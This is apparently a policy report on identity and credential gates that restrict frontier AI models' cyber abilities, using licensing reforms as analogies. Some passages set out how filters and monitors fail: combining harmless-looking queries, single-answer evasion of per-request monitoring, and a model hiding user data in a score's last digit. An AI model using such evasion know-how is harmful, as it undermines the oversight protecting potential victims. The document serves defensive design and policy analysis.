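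The details of a recognition law seem to affect how much it helps. Bae and Timmons found the largest employment gains in Missouri, Iowa, Idaho and Utah, none of which required an equivalent licence. In Nevada, where boards had to decide within 60 days, unemployment fell. New Jersey's law, which left boards a lot of discretion and excluded electricians and estate agents, helped least. These comparisons involve only a few states at a time, so local events could explain some of the differences. The Archbridge Institute, which published the brief, favours lighter licensing.

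### California's licences for undocumented immigrants

California passed a law in 2014 that stopped about 40 licensing boards from refusing applicants because of their immigration status. The boards had required a Social Security number, which undocumented immigrants don't have. The law made them accept a taxpayer number instead. Applicants still had to meet every other requirement, including exams.

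In *What Are the Effects of Allowing Undocumented Immigrants to Earn Occupational Licenses?*, the economist Bobby Chung compared undocumented immigrants in California with those in other states from 2009 to 2019. The government survey he used doesn't record legal status, so he inferred it from answers about citizenship, year of arrival, military service and public benefits. After a California law allowed undocumented immigrants to earn licenses, their employment rose by about one percentage point, and by about 1.5 points in the occupations the law covered.

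California also began giving undocumented immigrants driving licences in January 2015, which could have produced the same result. If it had, the gains should have appeared among bus, lorry and taxi drivers, but Chung found none there. He also found no sign that the newcomers displaced immigrants with legal status. But only California changed its law in this way, so it is hard to rule out every other cause specific to the state.

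The gains came in occupations that don't require a degree, such as construction, where the effect was about 1.9 points. Chung found no gains in occupations that do. This may be because degrees take years to earn, or because the law removed only one of two legal barriers. Santiago Canyon College's *Career Development without DACA*, a guide for Californian students, warns that licensed people without work authorisation still can't legally work as employees. They can work only as independent contractors or business owners. Builders and hairdressers commonly work this way, but it is much harder for people whose professions are mostly practised in hospitals.

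A state that stops denying licenses to people with old convictions could run into the same problem if employers still reject them after running their own background checks.

Rules on foreign doctors show a similar pattern. A US programme waives visa restrictions for some foreign-trained doctors, up to a cap in each state. Braga, Khanna and Turner (2023), in *Migration Policy and the Supply of Foreign Physicians*, found that raising the cap increased the supply of these doctors, particularly in states that didn't limit the waivers to primary care or certain workplaces. They found little evidence that these doctors replaced US-trained ones.

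### The end of the buprenorphine permit

The medicine buprenorphine helps people stop using opioids and prevents fatal overdoses. For about two decades, American doctors who could already prescribe stronger and more dangerous drugs needed an extra federal permit, the X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction. The permit normally required eight hours of training. *At a Crossroads*, a history of the permit, says that from 2006 doctors with the permit could treat up to 30 patients in their first year and up to 100 after that. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants became eligible in 2016 but had to complete 24 hours of training.

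The government abolished the separate permit for prescribing buprenorphine, along with its patient limits, in January 2023. As R Street's *Impact of Decriminalizing Buprenorphine Diversion* (2026) explains, the lighter rule that replaced them requires everyone who registers to prescribe controlled drugs to complete a single eight-hour course on addiction.

The figures below come from two accounts of a study by University of Michigan researchers: the university's *It’s easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* and an Associated Press report (2024). The last row is calculated from the first two.

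| Buprenorphine in the US | December 2022 | December 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 42,100 | 53,600 | +27% |
| Patients | about 830,000 | about 845,000 | +2% |
| Patients starting treatment | 46,500 | 48,200 | +4% |
| Patients per prescriber | about 20 | about 16 | −20% |

The permit requirement ended in every state at once, so no state kept it to serve as a comparison. *Examining the Impact of Eliminating the X Waiver on Buprenorphine Dispensation* (Bilden, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared Pennsylvania counties that had few permit holders with those that had more, 63 counties in all. If a shortage of permits had been holding back treatment, the counties with few permit holders should have gained most when the requirement ended. The difference between the two groups was −0.6% (95% confidence interval −7.5% to 6.2%). The method could miss a modest effect, or one that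 was the same in every county.

In Massachusetts, emergency doctors had been writing fewer buprenorphine prescriptions each month. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found that prescriptions levelled off after the permit requirement ended, but didn't increase.

*Assessing the Initial Impact of X-Waiver Elimination on Buprenorphine Prescribing* (2026) found a more favourable result in the health records of about 296,000 adults newly diagnosed with opioid addiction. The share who received buprenorphine rose from 18.8% in the two years before the waiver ended to 19.6% in the two years after. The odds of starting treatment rose by only about 5%, or by 14% after adjusting for differences between the patients. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over those four years could be responsible.

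Together, these studies suggest that abolishing the permit had at most a small effect on treatment but a much larger effect on the number of clinicians who prescribed.

### Why did so few extra patients get treatment?

Permits may not have been scarce in the country as a whole, in which case adding more would do little. The 42,100 prescribers in December 2022 could have treated about 1.26 million people if each had taken 30 patients, the lowest limit, but they treated about 830,000.

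The national total doesn't show local shortages, since an unused place in Boston doesn't help someone in rural Texas. The total also counts places that clinicians were allowed to offer, but many clinicians may not have wanted 30 patients with addiction, and removing the permit wouldn't have changed that.

An earlier change had a similar result. In April 2021, the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians who treated no more than 30 patients with buprenorphine. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined 33 communities in four states. The number of permit holders grew faster in three of the states, but the number who prescribed the drug and the number of patients who received it generally did not increase.

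Insurance seems to have mattered more. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes research on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Between 2018 and 2024, buprenorphine prescribing rose 27.3% in states that newly widened Medicaid eligibility and fell 2.1% in states that never did. States that widen Medicaid may also do more about addiction in other ways, so insurance may not explain the whole difference.

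The return of Medicaid eligibility reviews could also have hidden some of the benefit of ending the permit. States had suspended the reviews during the pandemic and resumed them at about the time the permit ended, so some patients may have lost their insurance just as more clinicians became able to treat them.

Other rules stayed in place. Some states restricted prescribing by anyone who wasn't a doctor, or made patients wait for an insurer's approval. This matters most for nurse practitioners, whose prescribing grew especially fast after 2021, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. *Impact of the X-Waiver Elimination on Buprenorphine Prescribing by Non-Physician Clinicians* (2025) found that ending the permit had an immediate effect on prescribing by physician assistants. Prescribing by nurse practitioners was already rising each year, and the rise did not speed up, whether or not their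 state restricted them.

Wider powers for nurse practitioners have a better record on price, as the cheaper child check-ups showed, than on access to this drug.

Practical help did more for buprenorphine patients than removing the permit requirement. In 2017, a Michigan programme began giving clinicians free consultations and training, and it reached some counties before others. The University of Michigan reports that the numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply in counties soon after the programme arrived, but not in counties it had not yet reached. The study ended in 2020, when clinicians still needed the permit. The programme may have started in counties where clinicians were most eager, which would exaggerate its effect.

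Extra training can make a nervous doctor more willing to treat patients, which a fee or a long form can't do. *Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment* found that pharmacies dispensed more buprenorphine in places where the state required more education than the federal permit did. The study compared places at one point in time, so states with more treatment may have been more likely to adopt such rules.

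AI programmes also have several requirements in a row. If OpenAI stopped asking individuals for a hardware key, more people might qualify, but a volunteer would still need a paid plan and enough free time to check the flaws a model reports. A developer's count of approved users, like the count of prescribers, can rise by a quarter without much more work getting done.

### Did people hear about the change?

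A reform can take a long time to reach everyone. In a 2024 online survey of 959 physicians, 18% didn't know that the special permit for prescribing buprenorphine had ended. Among those who had never held the permit, about a quarter had begun prescribing the drug. Physicians who answer a survey about addiction treatment probably follow the subject more closely than their colleagues, so the true share who didn't know could be higher.

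California's law drew attention from people with a strong reason to keep track of it. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported that about 200 students had signed up to study after it passed. One had run her own salon for a dozen years before coming to the United States, where she tried to get a cosmetology licence and was told that she couldn't apply without a Social Security number. But someone who had assumed for years that a licence was impossible might never check whether the law had changed.

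The first people to use an easier route may also be those who were already well placed. *Characteristics and Prescribing Patterns of Clinicians Waivered to Prescribe Buprenorphine* compared clinicians who used the 2021 training exemption with those who got the permit the ordinary way. Exemption users were more likely to be physicians and to work in cities. The exemption saved them a day of training but didn't add clinics in places that had none.

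### Did harm rise?

Buprenorphine usually protects against overdose, but it can contribute to one. The best available check on whether this happened more often after the permit ended is *Description of Buprenorphine-Involved Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026), a conference abstract that examined 15,096 opioid deaths in Illinois from 2019 to 2024. Tests found buprenorphine in 1.8% of those who died in 2020 and 2.7% in 2024. The abstract reports no significant change in the rate or its trend when the permit ended.

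The higher percentage in 2024 mostly reflects a fall in other opioid deaths. Buprenorphine was present in 46 deaths in 2020 and 49 in 2024, while total opioid deaths fell from 2,634 to 1,849. With so few cases, the study could have missed a small increase. It was also unlikely to find a large one, because ending the permit requirement barely increased the number of people taking the drug.

The studies of licence recognition and of California's law measured employment or access, but did not test whether harm to customers increased. Both reforms kept the main protection, because newcomers still had to have passed an exam or met a training requirement somewhere. The new buprenorphine prescribers likewise could already prescribe other controlled drugs.

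These reforms are therefore a better guide to dropping duplicate checks than to dropping the only one. A developer that accepted a security tester already vetted by a competitor would be doing something like what Arizona did. A developer that let anyone use its model to write exploits would admit people nobody had checked, including attackers who had been waiting for access.

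## Which gate designs would exclude fewer legitimate users?

Developers would probably turn away fewer legitimate users if they gated only dangerous tasks, accepted several kinds of proof and let rejected applicants correct mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this. But neither appears to have published rejection rates from before and after a change in its rules, so most designs are supported only by argument or by experience in other fields.

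### Gating fewer tasks

The simplest way to exclude fewer people is to require credentials for fewer tasks. A developer can train filters to detect hazardous tasks, ask for credentials only from users who need those tasks, and sell everything else to anyone. Anthropic does this with Fable and Mythos, so someone who can't get verified can still use Fable for physics or bookkeeping.

A narrower filter is less secure because it mistakenly lets through more of the harmless-looking questions that an attacker can combine. Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether attackers benefited too.

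In biology, *BioTIER* recommends removing the most dangerous content from models' training data. A model that never learned the material gives an attacker less to extract, so the developer has less to protect with a gate. But a virologist with a good reason to ask about it couldn't get an answer by showing a credential. The only exception would be for researchers checking that the removal had worked.

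### Testing a three-tier proposal

In autumn 2026, Toh and Jain proposed sorting whole AI systems into three access tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Tier 1, for learning, would contain small models that anyone could download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, would contain stronger models and require registration, identity checks and usage records, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Tier 3 would contain the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes and with full logging.

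An evaluator would score each system on four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Each scale points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest one:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching tool.

This rule would exclude far more people than the current gates do if it were applied to today's models. Fable 5.2 is at the frontier of capability, so it belongs in Tier 3. Read literally, the proposal would require a novelist or a physicist to join a vetted organisation before using a model that anyone can now buy. Toh and Jain also mention vetted researchers, so some individuals might get access, but they don't explain how. Less capable systems would also move towards Tier 3 if they work for long periods with authority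 to act for their users, which could affect many ordinary programming agents.

Taking the highest of four scores also makes it more likely that a harmless system is rated too high. If each scale wrongly places 5% of harmless systems in Tier 3, and the mistakes are independent, about 19% of harmless systems end up there (1 − 0.95⁴). The same rule catches more dangerous systems. If each scale misses 30% of them, again independently, all four miss fewer than 1% (0.3⁴). The rule makes sense if missing one dangerous system would be catastrophic, but it excludes more legitimate users.

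The most useful part of Toh and Jain's proposal is that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would set and publish the criteria and the evidence required for each tier. Applicants could then cite a public standard, which they can't do with the US framework for trusted partners because it is unpublished. But the proposal includes no appeal route and no data, and its graph of how access should narrow as capability rises is only illustrative.

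Applying the scales to abilities rather than whole systems would fix much of the problem. Toh and Jain's own mathematics could support this, because they define the permitted breadth of access, B, as the widest access, X, that keeps expected risk, R, within a limit:

B = max{X : R ≤ R_max}.

The limit would allow even anonymous users to get help with a novel, but the developer might need identity checks and logs for exploit writing. This would resemble Anthropic's current arrangement, except that an outside body would decide which abilities to gate.

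### Accepting different kinds of proof

For tasks that stay behind the gate, developers can let applicants prove they are legitimate in different ways. Suppose 60% of legitimate testers have a certificate, 40% have public credit for finding a flaw and 30% have a client reference. If the three are independent, accepting any one of them would admit 83% of legitimate testers (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7), while requiring all three would admit only 7%. In practice, a person with one often has another, so the benefit of accepting any one would be smaller.

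Letting applicants choose which proof to submit also helps attackers. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of faking each of three documents, the chance of faking at least one is 14%. Developers can limit this risk by accepting only evidence they can check at its source. Anthropic asks applicants for links to public registries or certificate issuers' pages, and already gives testing firms a choice of four proofs.

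Credit for finding a flaw in well-known software may have become harder to earn. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared firms that had access through Project Glasswing with Chinese firms. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed within six months. Outside researchers who had searched the code of the firms with access reported about half as many flaws there, but they moved to code that the model had not reached. Developers should therefore also give credit for flaws found in obscure software, or newcomers will lose one of the few ways they can prove themselves without an employer.

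### Letting individuals in

Developers could let individuals apply for the tiers that allow authorised attacks. They could also give these applicants access to a lower tier while they wait, as Anthropic already does for organisations.

The main obstacle for freelancers is the security controls that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access, since they have no IT department to provide them. Anthropic could provide some of these controls itself by requiring freelancers to work on a remote computer that it runs and that can connect only to systems they have permission to test.

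Scientists already use a similar arrangement for sensitive data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends trusted research environments for biological data that could help someone train a dangerous model. In these environments, approved users run their code where the data is held and can take out only results that have passed a risk check. For security testing, the risk check would be the weak point, because an exploit can be a few lines of text that a dishonest user could memorise or photograph on the screen.

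### Vouching

If an applicant lacks the required proof, an organisation that knows them could vouch for them instead. A university might confirm that a student works on a particular project, or a national cyber-response team, which coordinates its country's response to attacks, might confirm that a volunteer has reported flaws responsibly. The developer would need to check each organisation only once.

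OpenAI has announced a similar pilot in the United States with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state, local, tribal and territorial authorities defend their systems. The pilot combines Daybreak access with guided training. When GPT-5.4-Cyber was OpenAI's newest cyber model, Lawfare, a site about law and national security, criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for having no concrete plan to turn access into better defence for the organisations most in need. The pilot partly answers that criticism, though only for Americans.

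*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes that developers keep access open for national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries, even when they restrict it for others. British or Canadian defenders could then keep working if the June suspension were repeated. The rule wouldn't help honest defenders in countries that aren't allies.

Vouching also invites favouritism. A professor may recommend students from their own circle, and a government team may refuse to help a researcher who has embarrassed a ministry. Punishing organisations when someone they recommended misuses a model would make them more careful, but they might then recommend only people with long careers. Letting applicants choose among several unrelated organisations would reduce each one's power.

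Some online communities let ordinary people vouch for one another. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes how BrightID and Proof of Humanity use social connections to establish that an account belongs to a real, unique person. Vouching could help someone without documents, but it doesn't verify their skill or intentions, and a group of friends could agree to vouch for an attacker.

### Approvals that work across developers

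An applicant approved by one developer must apply again to the next. Anthropic also requires separate approval for a customer's Claude and developer accounts, which it treats as separate organisations, while OpenAI lets an organisation apply once for both its developer platform and ChatGPT.

Sharing approvals between companies would resemble US states recognising each other's professional licences, but the effect depends on what the companies share. In the hypothetical case below, three developers each reject 10% of legitimate applicants and 80% of attackers. Their mistakes are independent, and everyone applies to all three.

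| Hypothetical rule | Legitimate applicants who get all three models | Legitimate applicants who get at least one | Attackers who get all three | Attackers who get at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides separately | 73% | 99.9% | 0.8% | 49% |
| All three follow one decision | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Approval by any developer counts everywhere | 99.9% | 99.9% | 49% | 49% |

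A single decision stops the most attackers, but it leaves one in ten legitimate applicants without access to any model. If developers share approvals but not refusals, almost every legitimate applicant gets all three models. Sharing approvals is no less secure than separate decisions if an attacker needs only one model, since 49% of attackers get at least one either way. It is much less secure if one model is far more dangerous than the others, because an attacker approved by any developer gets that model too. In practice, developers' mistakes also partly overlap, because a person whose passport the software can't read may be refused by every company.

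Developers need to agree on what an approval means before they can recognise one another's approvals. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls for common names for access levels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such levels, based on how much of a model's inner workings a tester can see. Both papers concern outside experts who test models for danger, so ordinary customers would need a different scale, based on which tasks they can use a model for.

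### Proving eligibility without revealing identity

Cryptography can reduce what applicants have to reveal, which might reassure those who avoid identity checks. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them.

An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then gives them one to keep on a phone. When they join an online service, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Each service sees a different pseudonym, which it can recognise on later visits. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services work together.

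An AI developer could use a personhood credential to limit each person to one account and to stop a banned user from returning under a new name. But the credential wouldn't prove that the holder was a security researcher, or reveal whom to report to the police after an attack. Adler and colleagues designed it to counter fake accounts and automated deception, not to control access to dangerous abilities.

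Having several issuers would let people choose one they trust, and some could accept evidence other than government ID. But if five issuers each gave a person one credential, a banned attacker could come back four times. Attackers could also steal or buy credentials. A hostile government that issued credentials could deny them to dissidents. Adler and colleagues also warn that refugees may struggle to get or keep credentials, and say that people shouldn't lose access because they change citizenship or residence.

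Parts of the personhood credential idea are already in use. British Columbia issues a similar credential, and Worldcoin, a company that scans people's irises to establish that they are unique, reported 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Neither example shows how many people a personhood credential would help gain access to powerful AI.

The later paper *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype meant to prove expertise as well. It reads a person's private accounts without showing them to anyone. The user logs in through a program running in a sealed part of a computer's hardware. The program collects records, and a language model uses them to answer a fixed question, such as how much the person knows about electronics. The hardware signs the answer, and whoever receives it can check the signature without seeing the records. In principle, a researcher could use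 the method to prove years of confidential security work.

The prototype was fairly easy to mislead. Breckenridge and colleagues used 100 samples of 20 Amazon purchases each to rate people's knowledge of electronics on a ten-point scale, with the answers of three leading models as the reference. Without cheating, the score was off by 0.45 points on average. An attacker who made $20 of well-chosen extra purchases increased the average error to 1.24 points, and $100 increased it to 1.75. The attack was simple, so a determined cheat might do better. An AI developer could count only older records, so that people couldn't improve their score with purchases made the day before they apply.

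Private information can also leak through the model's answer. Whoever supplies the language model could train it to hide a fact about the user in the last digit of a score. In tests, this revealed the user's gender 55–65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Rejected applicants would want the model to explain its score in words, but Breckenridge and colleagues expect this to make leaks worse, because text has more room for a hidden signal.

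Proving simple facts doesn't require a language model. For example, a bug bounty company could sign a statement that firms had accepted twelve of a researcher's reports, without describing any of the flaws.

### Monitoring in place of some proof

Developers could ask for less evidence at the start and monitor use more closely afterwards. New users might get a small allowance that grows if their work looks legitimate. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use for visiting auditors, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the job requires, and records of everything the visitor does. These would suit applicants with no track record, since the developer could see what they did with the model.

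How well monitoring works depends on how many answers an attacker needs. If a monitor catches each harmful request with a probability of 20%, an attacker who needs ten answers has an 11% chance of getting them all unnoticed (0.8¹⁰), while one who needs a single answer has an 80% chance. Monitoring is therefore a better replacement for proof in long hacking projects than in biology, where one answer might be dangerous.

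Monitoring can also produce false rejections. If a tester sends 1,000 legitimate requests a month and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a false alarm, there is a 63% chance of at least one alarm that month. If every alarm suspends the account, a tester who was easily approved could lose access in the middle of a job.

Keeping records of security work also creates a privacy risk, because the records may describe unrepaired flaws, which would make them valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep these records in cloud systems the organisations control. Its published rules don't offer individuals this option, and some independent testers may have promised their clients not to share data with anyone. Developers could keep only the records they need and delete them on a fixed date, although investigators might later want the deleted ones.

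Monitoring also conflicts with anonymous credentials. If a user's pseudonyms with different developers can't be linked, one developer can't use them to warn another that the user is dangerous. Developers could reasonably accept a pseudonym for low-risk work and require a real name for writing exploits.

### Paying for keys and credits

OpenAI offers a discounted pair of hardware security keys in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Yubico, which makes the keys, extended the offer on 1 September to ten more countries, including Egypt, Japan and Mexico (Yubico, 2026). Applicants elsewhere can use another suitable key at the market price.

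Applicants buy the key before the identity check, so anyone who fails the check has already paid for one. OpenAI could instead check identity first and send a free key to those who pass, before giving them access. If a key cost $60 with postage, supplying 10,000 people would cost $600,000. Attackers would gain little from this, because they can already buy keys.

Credits currently favour people who need less help. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits and sought teams with a "proven track record" of finding and repairing flaws. Reserving a small share for first projects would let newcomers build such a record. Some of these credits would go to people who achieve nothing, but a low cap on each award would limit the loss.

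### Reasons, deadlines and a second reviewer

Applicants who get a vague refusal message can't tell what went wrong, so they don't know whether to take a better photograph or give up. Another forum post about OpenAI's check, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, describes the same vague message, although the user said OpenAI's system had previously listed the account as eligible.

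Developers could tell rejected applicants in writing that the photograph was blurred, the names didn't match or the evidence of past work was too weak. Detailed reasons also help attackers, who can change whatever failed and try again, so developers could be precise about documents and vague about signs of misuse. For example, "We need stronger evidence of permission to test" would help an honest applicant without describing the fraud checks.

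Anthropic already sets target times for most decisions, but not for Red Team Access. Missing a deadline needs to have a consequence. Sending overdue applications to a senior reviewer, and giving applicants lower-tier access in the meantime, would be safer than approving them automatically, because attackers could flood the queue with applications and wait for approval.

Letting rejected applicants appeal to a second reviewer could correct some of the first reviewer's mistakes. In the earlier example with 100,000 legitimate users and 100 attackers, the gate rejected 5,000 users and 80 attackers. Suppose half of each rejected group appeals, and the second reviewer admits 60% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the attackers. That lets in 1,500 more legitimate users and four more attackers. If access is worth $2,000 to each legitimate user, appeals are worthwhile as long as each additional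 attacker does less than $750,000 of harm on average, before counting the reviewers' pay.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows whether a real reviewer would do as well. A reviewer who sees the first decision before reading the evidence may just agree with that decision. Anthropic lets applicants download their submissions, so they could at least give a new reviewer the same file.

### Publishing approval rates

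Publishing approval rates would show developers and outsiders which groups the rules exclude, though it wouldn't admit anyone directly. The figures would need to be broken down by both country and type of applicant, such as firm or individual. Suppose a developer approves 90% of firms and 50% of individuals in every country. In a country where 900 firms and 100 individuals apply, the overall rate is 86%. In a country where 20 firms and 80 individuals apply, it is 58%. The developer treats the two countries identically, but the overall rates make it look biased against the second.

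If only one person applied from a small country, a published refusal could identify them, so developers might combine small groups in the figures they publish. Attackers could also use detailed figures to learn which kind of applicant most often gets through.

Approval doesn't guarantee use. Lavinda recommends that academic programmes also record whether researchers obtained permission to use an award, how long they took to start and whether they continued. Similar figures for security programmes would show whether a volunteer who passed the gate could afford to use the model.

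### When should a gate end?

A gate protects less once attackers can download an equally capable model. Gorsky argues that restricting Mythos works only while its abilities remain rare. Developers could plan for this by setting a review date and naming the test score that justified the gate. If an open-weight model reached the same score, the gate would end unless the developer published a reason to keep it.

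Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a gate around a given level of ability might last about half a year. Newer models would still have gates, which would keep excluded testers months behind approved ones, but excluded testers would no longer wait indefinitely for each model.

Lifting the gate could still help some attackers. A high score on a test doesn't prove that an open-weight model works equally well in a real attack, and some criminals lack the skill or hardware to run one, so they might prefer a convenient service from Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer could at least monitor and ban them there, which nobody can do when a model runs on an attacker's own machine.

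Keeping the gate also has a security drawback. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* concludes that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome depends on the relative capabilities of the two sides. Defenders still excluded by the gate would then face attackers with better models.

### An independent researcher in Nairobi

Suppose Achieng, a security researcher in Nairobi, earns her living from bug bounties on mobile payment apps. She has a Kenyan identity card, an old phone and a bank card. She has no employer, company or professional certificate, and the firms that accepted her twelve best reports won't let her publish them. She thinks she has found a flaw in one app that would let a thief empty other people's accounts. The app's bounty rules allow her to write an exploit and test it on accounts she owns.

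She first buys a paid plan from Anthropic and applies for Defense Access with her identity card and a description of her work. If Anthropic approves her, Claude can help her confirm that the flaw is real. It won't help her develop the exploit, because that requires Red Team Access.

She could register a company to apply for that tier, but the new company would have no public credit for finding a flaw and would lack the two certified testers that the small-firm route requires.

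OpenAI offers her less. It doesn't name the regions where Daybreak is unavailable, so she has to check through her account whether she can get it. The discounted keys aren't available in Kenya, so she must find a suitable one herself before the identity check begins. If she passes, she gets defensive access to models a step behind the newest.

A redesigned gate could treat her differently at each step:

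| Step | Anthropic or OpenAI today | Redesigned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Document check, with no explanation of a refusal at OpenAI | Specific reason for a failed check, another attempt, then a human reviewer |
| Security key | She buys it before OpenAI's identity check | The developer sends one after she passes |
| Past work | Public evidence carries the most weight | The bounty company signs a statement that firms accepted twelve reports |
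| Exploit writing | Organisations only | 90 days on a remote computer that can reach only the test accounts |
| Refusal | Reapply, with no outside appeal | Written reason and a second reviewer within ten days |
| Other developers | A new application each time | They accept her approval for the same tasks |

She begins with defensive access while the developer checks the bounty company's statement. If the company won't sign one, she can ask a university lecturer or Kenya's national cyber-response team. She needs more than one choice because the team might refuse if she has criticised a government system. The developer then approves her for this app only, records her work, and deletes the records 30 days after the company repairs the flaw.

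An attacker with a genuine bounty record could pass the same checks. The remote computer would stop him from attacking other people's accounts directly, but he could copy the exploit by hand and sell it. The developer would know who he was, though that might not recover the stolen money. Achieng also takes a risk, because for several weeks the developer's records contain instructions for robbing the app's customers.

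Under today's rules, she can still write the exploit herself or download an open-weight model to help, and no developer would have a record of what she did.
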